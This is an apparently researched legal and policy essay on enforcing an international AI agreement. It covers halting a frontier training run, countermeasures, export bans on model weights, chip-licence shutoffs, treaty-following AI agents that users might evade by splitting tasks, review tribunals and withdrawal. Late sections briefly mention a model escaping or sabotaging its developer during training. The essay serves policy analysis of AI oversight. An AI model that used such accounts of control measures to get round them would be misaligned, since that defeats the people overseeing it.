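If the Security Council does nothing, other states can respond on their own with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach an obligation but are lawful because they respond to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, but it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

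A 1978 dispute between the United States and France shows how one state can retaliate against another. France stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States responded with an order that would have barred some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found that the order did not appear clearly disproportionate.

If A ignored a halt order, C could likewise suspend a trade concession that it owed A. C would not need to show that the training run had harmed it in particular, because the Commission's articles treat every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a cap on AI training seems similar enough for the same rule to apply.

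C has no such right against B, because B broke no promise to C by letting someone train a model. C could respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cancelling aid. But B could take countermeasures against A if A breached the trade treaty by carrying out the halt.

### Penalties on companies and access to chips

The developer faces a more direct threat of punishment from A's government than from the agency. Article IX of both MIRI drafts requires each party to give a national agency the power to penalise people and organisations that do prohibited research. The drafts are less specific about penalties for prohibited training, which they only require parties to ban and prevent. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest that parties explore treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against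 humanity.

Even a large fine can be less than a developer would lose by halting. The EU's AI Act, which does not cover halts, lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, less than the $493 million in rent it would waste by leaving its chips idle for 90 days. A fine that increased every day, with personal liability for executives, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

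A could also order the data centre's operator to block the training work. Under a take-or-pay contract the operator receives its rent anyway, so it has little reason to risk prosecution. The draft from If Anyone Builds It suggests the subtler method of restricting the bandwidth between chips so that they can still run models but cannot easily train large ones.

The same order should ban the export of the partly trained model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could in theory copy to B in less than half an hour. The files needed to resume training are larger, but an export ban issued the next morning could still be too late.

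Refusing to sell chips is a slower method. It would hardly affect a developer whose chips are already installed, though it could prevent the next training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three parts: stopping anyone from acquiring computing power outside the agreement's control, detecting any that exists, and preventing controlled computing power from escaping. They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point", which can be measured in FLOP, for example. If dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, a chip embargo could reach that point while the treaty is still in force.

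Parties could also close their markets, as far as trade treaties allow, to any model that a company trained in defiance of a halt. This would affect B's parent company if it wanted customers in A and C, but it would not deter a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research or for B's armed forces.

### The seabed-mining dispute

Seabed mining in international waters is testing how effective an agency's exclusive authority is when a powerful non-party rejects it. The law-of-the-sea convention, as quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), gives the International Seabed Authority a mandate to "organize, regulate, and control" mineral activities on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The convention has 172 parties, but the United States is not one of them, so neither the Authority's mandate nor the 1994 priority clause binds it.

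In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relied on a 1980 statute that Congress had meant to be temporary while states negotiated the convention. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied through a new American subsidiary. Alberts and Alegría count at least seven companies and about a dozen applications since the order in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. In the Pacific zone that interests miners most, companies have requested or received areas under American law that total about half of what the Authority has allotted there.

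The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, maintains that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas and that the United States need only have reasonable regard for other states' interests. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this.

The Authority cannot discipline NOAA, but it has power over its own contractors. Two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Parts of their exploration areas overlap with the American application, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Authority's council asked its legal and technical commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The two subsidiaries sued the Authority in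 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the suit as the chamber's first contentious case.

On 18 July 2026 the chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the contractors the information they had requested about the inquiry. The order can fairly be described as either a gain or a defeat for the contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) presents it as an important gain, because contractors can now challenge the Authority before it makes a final decision. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reports it as a defeat, because the inquiry can continue.

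That same month the Authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract for five years because the company had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Governments stressed that the extension was "not a sign of approval" of the company's conduct. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, complained that the council had rewarded the company and set no clear deadline for the inquiry.

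The American process has moved faster. NOAA found The Metals Company's expanded application fully compliant in May 2026. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December. Conservation groups are challenging NOAA's certification, a step short of a licence, of an exploration application from the company. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes their case, which concerns transparency under American law rather than the Authority's rights.

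No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority may still prevail. The convention forbids its parties to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules, which could deter buyers and lenders. But more than a year after the order, the Authority had not finished deciding whether its own contractors had done anything wrong. Such a delay would matter more for AI, because a developer could finish several training runs during the inquiry, while the minerals would still be on the seabed.

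Learning from the contractors' position, the AI agency could require the developer's whole corporate group to obey halt orders as a condition of each permit. The permit would be suspended automatically if a related company continued the work elsewhere. If the parent finished the run in B, it would lose its permission to train models in A and C, whether or not B consented.

### Disputes and protective actions in the MIRI drafts

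Article XI of both MIRI drafts sets a fast timetable for disputes. A party that suspects a breach notifies the other party and the agency's head and council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter period because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

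If the answer does not settle the matter, the council can request documents or an inspection. If it finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The drafts set no deadline for this finding.

If Anyone Builds It gives the full text of Article XII, which lets parties seize chip clusters, launch cyberattacks and carry out military strikes, even against non-parties. A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement's main rules. Except in an emergency, it must first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

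The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards and can punish misuse. In the version by Scher and colleagues, that review would do little to restrain the two states most capable of such an attack, because the council acts by consensus.

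A definition in the earlier draft makes Article XII broader than it looks, because development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, training the DeepSeek-R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. If a company in B repeated this training, the parties would assume it was aiming at superintelligence, even though the public can already download the model. An attack on the company would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but B would have good reason to consider that weak protection.

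### The self-defence argument

The opening paragraph of Article XII justifies these powers as self-defence. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The development of superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state.
2. States have a right to defend themselves under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
3. The threat could be so large and sudden that a state that waited for it to materialise would be too late.
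4. A state may therefore use necessary and proportionate force in advance to stop the development.

The first premise is a forecast, and experts disagree about it. The parties can accept it among themselves, but B has not accepted anything.

The second premise leaves out the requirement of an armed attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Training a model is not a use of force, even if the model later turns out to be deadly.

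The third premise is the most persuasive, because a right of self-defence would be useless if it began only after everyone was dead. Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before an imminent attack lands. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. But this test assumes that somebody is about to attack. A developer in B that expects to control its model is not planning an attack, and other states usually have time to deliberate when a run has two months left.

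The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq could build a nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Scher and colleagues cite other cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Powerful states have used force to stop dangerous technology, so it is fair to expect them to consider it for AI. But these cases do not establish that such force is lawful, and many international lawyers considered the 2025 strikes illegal. The conclusion therefore does not follow from Article 51 as most lawyers understand it, at least for a peaceful training run in a non-party.

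Parties are in a somewhat different position because they have agreed to Article XII. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. It is doubtful whether advance consent is still valid if the government objects when the force is about to be used.

The parties' promise in Article XII not to call an attack aggression would not make the attack lawful, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. If Article XII conflicted with that norm, the whole treaty would be void, including its training limits and inspections, because Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention bars a court from deleting the offending article and keeping the rest. The drafters could reply that necessary and proportionate action isn't aggression, and a court might read the article narrowly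 to save the treaty. Allowing force only "in accordance with the Charter of the United Nations" would be safer.

The Security Council could authorise force against a training run that it considered a threat to the peace. Such force would be lawful even against B, but any of the five permanent members could veto the authorisation.

Scher and colleagues defend their explicit wording by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and that written limits make misuse less likely. Both points are reasonable, but explicit wording also gives states outside the agreement a strong reason to fear it. They might hide their data centres or protect them with air defences, which would make inspection harder.

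### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, a recent paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building compliance into the AI systems that states use. These "treaty-following agents" would generally obey their users but refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty. For example, an agent would refuse an official's order to arrange a secret shipment of chips to an undeclared site.

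The proposal's main attraction is that states could verify the design of one another's agents and then rely less on intrusive monitoring of how governments use them. The agents might also avoid exploiting loopholes in the treaty. But the proposal covers only agents that states deploy, in areas such as logistics, intelligence and military operations, and leaves private companies for later work, so it would not stop the developer in the example. An extended version might, if the developer used an agent to manage its training run and the agent refused to resume the run before day 90.

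The technical conditions are demanding. The agent would have to interpret a treaty correctly and refuse prohibited tasks even when a user disguised their purpose or split them into innocent-looking steps. Other states would need proof that the agent in use was the one they had examined. Even then, an official could give the job to a different agent or a person.

The legal questions are also unsettled. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an AI agent's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, and that giving agents legal personhood is unnecessary and possibly harmful. Agents could interpret treaties under the ordinary Vienna Convention rules, or states could write special rules and create a body to settle disagreements.

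The choice of designated treaty would matter as much as a priority clause. If A's agents followed the AI agreement, they would carry out a halt even if A's trade treaty with B forbade it. The software would determine which treaty A obeyed in practice, but A would still be liable to B for breaking the trade treaty.

### Stopping the run in time

Suppose that 60 days of training remain when the halt order arrives. How quickly anyone could stop the run depends on who refuses.

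If the developer alone refuses, A can stop it within a day or two. An official orders the data centre's operator to block the training work, a court backs the order with an injunction, and the export ban keeps the model in A. This works only if A passed the law beforehand.

If A itself refuses, most of the other enforcement measures are too slow. C could have A's explanation in five days, and the council might find a violation in the second week. That would leave about seven weeks for sanctions or countermeasures to change A's decision. They could work if A depends heavily on its partners, but a government that has decided to defy the agency will expect such pressure. Automatic UN sanctions would take effect with 30 days of training left, and suspension, if it took as long as it did for Syria, would come long after the run had ended.

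Technical controls could act faster. Both MIRI drafts consider mechanisms built into chips. One possible design would require a new licence for each chip every week to take part in large training runs. The agency could then end the run by not renewing the licences, without waiting for A to act. The system would have to be in place before the dispute, and nobody has shown that it could resist tampering by a government that physically holds the chips. A would also be letting a foreign body shut down some of its most valuable infrastructure, which few governments would accept without strict limits on when that power could be used.

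If the training moves to B, A is unlikely to find a lawful way to stop it within 60 days unless B agrees or the Security Council acts. Sabotage or an airstrike might stop it within hours, but would probably be illegal and could start a war. A's best chance is therefore in the first few minutes, before anyone can copy the model. A should block outgoing transfers at the data centre before it tells the developer about the halt.

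## Reviewing orders and revising the agreement

If State A secures the data centre before it announces the halt, the developer learns of the order only once it is in force. The agency may have misread a test result, tested the wrong version of the model or gone beyond its powers. The developer then needs a body to complain to, and State A may want one too.

Reviewers could face three kinds of question. B might ask whether the halt conflicts with its trade treaty. The developer might ask whether the order was lawful and the evidence for it good enough. A few years later, any party might ask whether the agreement's compute thresholds still cover dangerous models.

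Judges can decide B's question slowly, because the answer mostly determines who owes money to whom. Whether the order is valid must be decided quickly, since the halt lasts only 90 days, and by people who understand both treaties and test reports. Governments and their engineers should set the thresholds, because courts have no good way to choose them.

### Forums for a complaint

| Forum | Who can bring a case | Usual duration | Power to suspend a halt |
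|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's council | Parties to the agreement | Days or weeks, if the agreement sets deadlines | Yes, by vote |
| Arbitration | States, or foreign investors whose treaty allows it | Three to five years | Can call for interim measures by A, but not by the agency |
| International Court of Justice | States, if both sides accept its jurisdiction | Several years, or weeks for an interim order | Can order A to suspend the halt, but has no power over the agency |
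| A's national courts | The developer, and sometimes its customers | Days for an injunction, months or years for a judgment | Can suspend A's order to the developer, but not A's duty to C |

The MIRI drafts provide only for review by the council, which MIRI's *Summary* describes as a possible "neutral arbitrator". But the council oversees the staff who order a pause, so it would be judging its own agency when it heard a complaint about one. The draft from If Anyone Builds It expressly lets parties appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a run, but it contains no express right to appeal a pause. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could presumably use its veto to lift a pause without giving reasons, so a developer in Kenya would have to persuade one of them to help.

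The drafts' rules on disputes follow the Chemical Weapons Convention but leave out the part that encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. The agency could not be a party to a case there anyway, because only states can. It could ask for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorised it to, but the question would have to fall within the scope of its work. In 1996 the court refused to advise the World Health Organization on whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the WHO's job was to deal with their effects on health.

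Review by a council followed by an appeal to a court can be very slow. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the aviation organisation's council that October. The four states argued that the council had no jurisdiction. The council rejected that argument, and they appealed to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against them in July 2020. It took nearly three years to settle whether the council could hear the case. A political settlement reopened the airspace in January 2021, before the council had decided Qatar's complaint.

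National courts are much faster, and the developer can go to one without asking any government. But they should not be the only place for review, because a judge in A may have no access to the agency's evidence and may be reluctant to stop a company that employs thousands of local people. A standing tribunal attached to the agency would be better for reviewing halt orders, if developers could sue there, as mining contractors can in the seabed chamber.

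### When nobody can hear an appeal

A tribunal's reliability also depends on how its members are appointed. At the World Trade Organization, a state that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Each appeal requires three of the body's seven members, but the United States blocked new appointments as members' terms ended, accusing the body of exceeding its powers and missing its 90-day deadline. The last member left in November 2020. All seven seats are still empty, although about 130 of the WTO's 166 members have repeatedly asked to fill them.

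Some states that lost WTO cases have avoided the rulings by appealing to a body that has no members. In November 2022 a panel found that Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore broke WTO rules. Indonesia appealed the next month and kept the ban. Some WTO members use a substitute arbitration process, which does work. Its first case, about European frozen chips sold in Colombia, took eleven weeks, which is fast for trade law but would use up most of a 90-day halt.

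An appeal to a tribunal with no judges cannot be decided, and at the WTO the delay benefits the state that lost. Under an AI agreement, who benefits would depend on whether an order to halt a training run stayed in force during the appeal. If the appeal suspended the order, the developer would appeal and finish the run. If the order stayed in force and had no end date, a government could make the halt permanent by refusing to appoint judges.

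The Chicago Convention on aviation uses both rules. A finding that an airline is not complying with the convention normally stays in force during an appeal, while an appeal suspends the council's other decisions. Halts should follow the rule for airline findings, but with a fixed expiry date so that they don't continue just because the tribunal has no judges to hear an appeal. To keep the tribunal staffed, the parties could also copy the International Court of Justice, whose judges are elected by majority vote, with no veto, and stay in office until they are replaced.

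### The Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list

The Security Council has had to build a review of urgent security measures against private people. Under pressure from cases such as *Kadi*, it created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from its al-Qaida sanctions list. Any person, company or group on the list may apply, with or without a lawyer. According to United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, an application can go by post or email and should refer to the entry in question. It then goes through four stages:

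1. For four months, which the Ombudsperson can extend by two, the office asks governments for information and evidence.
2. For another two months, again with a possible extension of two, the Ombudsperson questions the applicant and writes a report with a recommendation.
3. The sanctions committee, which has the same 15 members as the Council, normally considers the report within 30 days.
4. If the recommendation is to keep the name, the sanctions continue. If it is to remove the name, they end 60 days later unless the committee or the Council intervenes.

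The Ombudsperson's power comes from the last stage. According to United Nations guidance, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless all 15 committee members want to keep it or the matter goes to the full Council. Fourteen governments that disagree with the Ombudsperson therefore cannot keep a name on the list by themselves, although any one of them can ask for a referral. As of 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

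By March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. Malanjum (2025) reported in *رسالة مؤرخة 28 آذار/مارس 2025 موجهة إلى رئيسة مجلس الأمن* that the committee had decided 105 of them, granting 72 and refusing 33. *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (United Nations, 2025) records a further removal in June 2025.

Most listings could have been correct when they were made, despite the 69% success rate. The Ombudsperson asks whether a reasonable and credible basis for the listing exists today, so a man who has since left al-Qaida can succeed even if the Council was right to list him. People with hopeless cases may also not bother to apply.

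The process depends on governments answering letters. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, found that seven states had not replied in two cases that ended in 2024 (Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*). Some of the governments that had proposed a listing gave him their position without supporting information. His office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for seeing classified material, and he was trying to get more.

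Malanjum, whose resignation took effect in October 2025, said that a lack of travel funds also delayed one interview, and that the committee had to extend that case by two months. An AI agency's reviewers would need a budget that the council could not cut during a case.

### What a developer would need beyond that

The Ombudsperson's process is far too slow for reviewing a halt. The first two stages normally take at least six months, and the committee's review and the 60-day wait add three more. A 90-day halt would end half a year before the process did. The sanctions stay in force throughout, and the Ombudsperson cannot award compensation.

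Access to evidence is harder to arrange. The Ombudsperson may read classified material that the applicant never sees. In a dispute over a halt, most of the evidence would concern the developer's own model, so the agency should normally hand over the full test record. It might have good reason to withhold a few items, such as test questions about making a pathogen or an intelligence report that somebody has stolen the model.

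British courts deal with such material through special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person but generally cannot discuss the case with that person afterwards. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that this was fair to detained terrorism suspects only if they also learned enough about the allegations to answer them. A halted developer should at least learn which capability worried the agency, which model version it tested and what kind of test it used.

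The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It keeps information about declared training runs confidential until the agency decides that a run violates the treaty. The agency must then give every party enough information to judge for itself. Details of the accused developer's training methods could therefore go to dozens of governments, some with competing companies at home.

It would be safer to let the reviewers read the code on the developer's premises and send the council only their conclusions. The reviewers could also promise not to work for a rival developer for two years. Governments might accept this fairly easily, because both MIRI drafts already deny parties access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees.

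### A timetable for reviewing the halt

The following procedure is invented, and takes the Ombudsperson's office as its starting point.

- Day 0: The halt takes effect. The agency gives A and the developer written reasons, and the developer preserves the model and its training logs.
- Day 3: A judge and two engineers, all independent of the agency, check the papers. They ask whether the agreement covers this run, whether the agency followed its own rules, and whether the test result is genuine and belongs to this model. They can lift the halt or narrow it.
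- Day 25: A full panel rules on whether the evidence justifies the halt, after a hearing at which the developer may present its own tests.
- Day 30: The council votes.
- Day 90: The halt expires unless the agency renews it. To do so it must show that the danger remains, and the developer gets another hearing.

The panel's ruling on a halt to training would stand unless three-quarters of the council voted to overturn it. The halt would continue if the panel upheld it, and training could resume if the panel rejected it. On a council made up of the United States and China, overturning a ruling would take both countries' votes.

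Some governments will say that three or five unelected people should not have this much influence over a matter of national security. That is a fair complaint, but the Security Council accepted a similar arrangement for suspected terrorists, and here the council would still make the final decision.

The panel should not rule on whether the halt breaches A's trade treaty with B, because B never accepted the panel's authority and the ruling would not bind a trade or investment tribunal. A should carry out the halt and argue with B about compensation afterwards. The panel's findings would still help A in that dispute, since an investment tribunal is more likely to trust evidence that independent reviewers have tested.

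### Halting wrongly and lifting wrongly

A reviewer who is unsure has to decide which mistake would be worse. A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *C* be the cost of the halt, *L* the loss if the model causes a disaster, *p* the probability of that disaster without a halt, and *r* the share of the risk that a 90-day halt would remove. The halt is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

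The halt is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above about 5%, assuming that the $493 million in rent is its whole cost, that the possible loss is $100 billion, and that the halt removes a tenth of the risk. The developer could also lose sales because a rival gets to market first. The size of that loss is uncertain, but if it were $5 billion, the probability would have to be above about 55%.

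Someone who thinks the model could kill everyone would set *L* far above $100 billion. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies the halt, every renewal of it, and a halt to every other large run. Reviewers then can't use the calculation to tell a good order from a bad one. They would do better to ask for specific evidence about this model, such as a failed test that they can repeat, and let the people who set the thresholds judge the general danger of frontier AI.

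Money can make up for most of the harm from a wrongful halt, but failing to halt could allow a disaster that is beyond repair. That is a good reason to let the halt take effect before any hearing, and to give the agency the benefit of the doubt on day 3. By day 25 the agency has had time to repeat its test, so it should have to prove its case.

Wrongly lifting a halt can sometimes be reversed, however, because a dangerous model is usually trained before it is released. The panel could let training continue with weekly tests while keeping the ban on exporting the model, and the agency could stop the run again if the results got worse. This would often be better than a complete halt or no halt, but it would help little if the model might escape or sabotage its developer during training.

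False alarms also weaken political support for the agreement. If nine in ten halts turned out to be unnecessary, governments would start looking for ways to leave it, even though each halt might still pass the test above.

### A fund for wrongful orders

A company that asks an English court for an injunction before trial must normally promise to pay the other side's losses if the court later decides it should not have granted one. This makes people careful with urgent orders. The agency could make a similar promise, backed by a fund.

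Without a clear rule, compensation can be very small. In 2011 the EU froze the assets of Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, on grounds that the EU could not substantiate. The company asked for more than €7 million. In 2014 the EU's General Court awarded €50,000 for the damage to its reputation and nothing for lost business, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2017.

The fund might pay all of a developer's documented costs if the agency exceeded its powers or lacked adequate evidence, and half of them if the agency acted reasonably on a test that proved wrong. It should subtract whatever the developer earned from the chips in the meantime, and it should not cover lost profits.

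Developers could finance the fund through a permit fee of 1% of their computing costs, which would come to $20 million a year for the developer in the example. Twenty-five developers of that size would pay $500 million a year, enough to cover one 90-day halt in which a developer's computing spending was entirely wasted. Developers would complain about the fee but might prefer it to bearing such a loss alone.

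The fund would also reduce the conflict with investment treaties. Before paying the developer and its owner, it could require them to give up any other claim for the same loss. A would then be much less likely to face arbitration over an order it had only carried out. B could still complain as a state, but it would have less damage to cite.

### Keeping the rules up to date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has never been amended. Instead, its parties meet every five years to review how it is working, and any conclusions need consensus. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, and in 1995 the parties used this process to extend it indefinitely. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive document.

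Both MIRI drafts plan a conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues think even this may be too long an interval. They point out that in five years AI went from systems that couldn't hold a conversation to ones that solve hard exam questions. But neither draft lets the conference change anything. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and adoption has further requirements. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, other parties may only recommend amendments, which the council is "not obligated to adopt".

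Article XIII of both drafts will probably matter more in practice. It lets the agency test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. If models just under the ceiling became dangerous, the agency could find out without waiting for a conference. Publishing an annual summary of the results would let outsiders check whether a threshold was too high or too low.

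Unlike halts, thresholds should probably not expire automatically. If the parties had to renew a threshold every two years, any government able to block the renewal could remove it by letting it expire. An outdated threshold does less harm than none, as long as the agency can grant exceptions.

### Leaving the agreement

A party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but nobody has to approve the reasons. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day to complete the notice period. The other parties have never agreed on whether it validly left. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by requiring the full notice period to run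 again after a suspension.

The MIRI drafts use the same test but require 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The United States would have to give up or destroy hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars just after deciding that its supreme interests were in danger. Although such a clause might keep a smaller state from leaving, it is more likely to discourage a great power from joining.

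The length of the notice period matters for precedence because A remains a party until the period ends. If A gives notice on the day the halt order arrives, the halt still prevails over the trade treaty between A and C during that period. With three months' notice, A would leave the agreement at about the time the halt expired and could ignore a renewal. With 12 months' notice, the agency could renew the halt three times before A left.

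Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal releases a state from performing the treaty in future but does not affect existing claims. If A had let the run continue during the notice period, C could still hold A responsible for doing so.

The priority clause ends for A along with the rest of the agreement. The parts of the trade treaty that the agreement had overridden then apply in full again between A and C. The MIRI drafts would require C to treat A as a non-party and refuse it AI chips, while the trade treaty might oblige C to sell them. C could no longer rely on the priority clause against A, so it could face the same kind of conflict that A had with B.

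Article 70 lets a treaty set its own terms for what happens after a party withdraws, so the drafters could preserve some of the agreement's priority. For example, a clause could provide that halts ordered before A left, and measures other parties took to protect themselves, would prevail over the trade treaty for two more years. A would have accepted that clause when it joined, but B would be no more bound by it than before.

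If A left the agreement, the developer would not automatically be free from halts. The law that A passed to carry them out would normally remain in force until A's parliament repealed it, so an official could still stop a training run. A binding Security Council resolution would also still bind A, because A's duty to obey it comes from the UN Charter.
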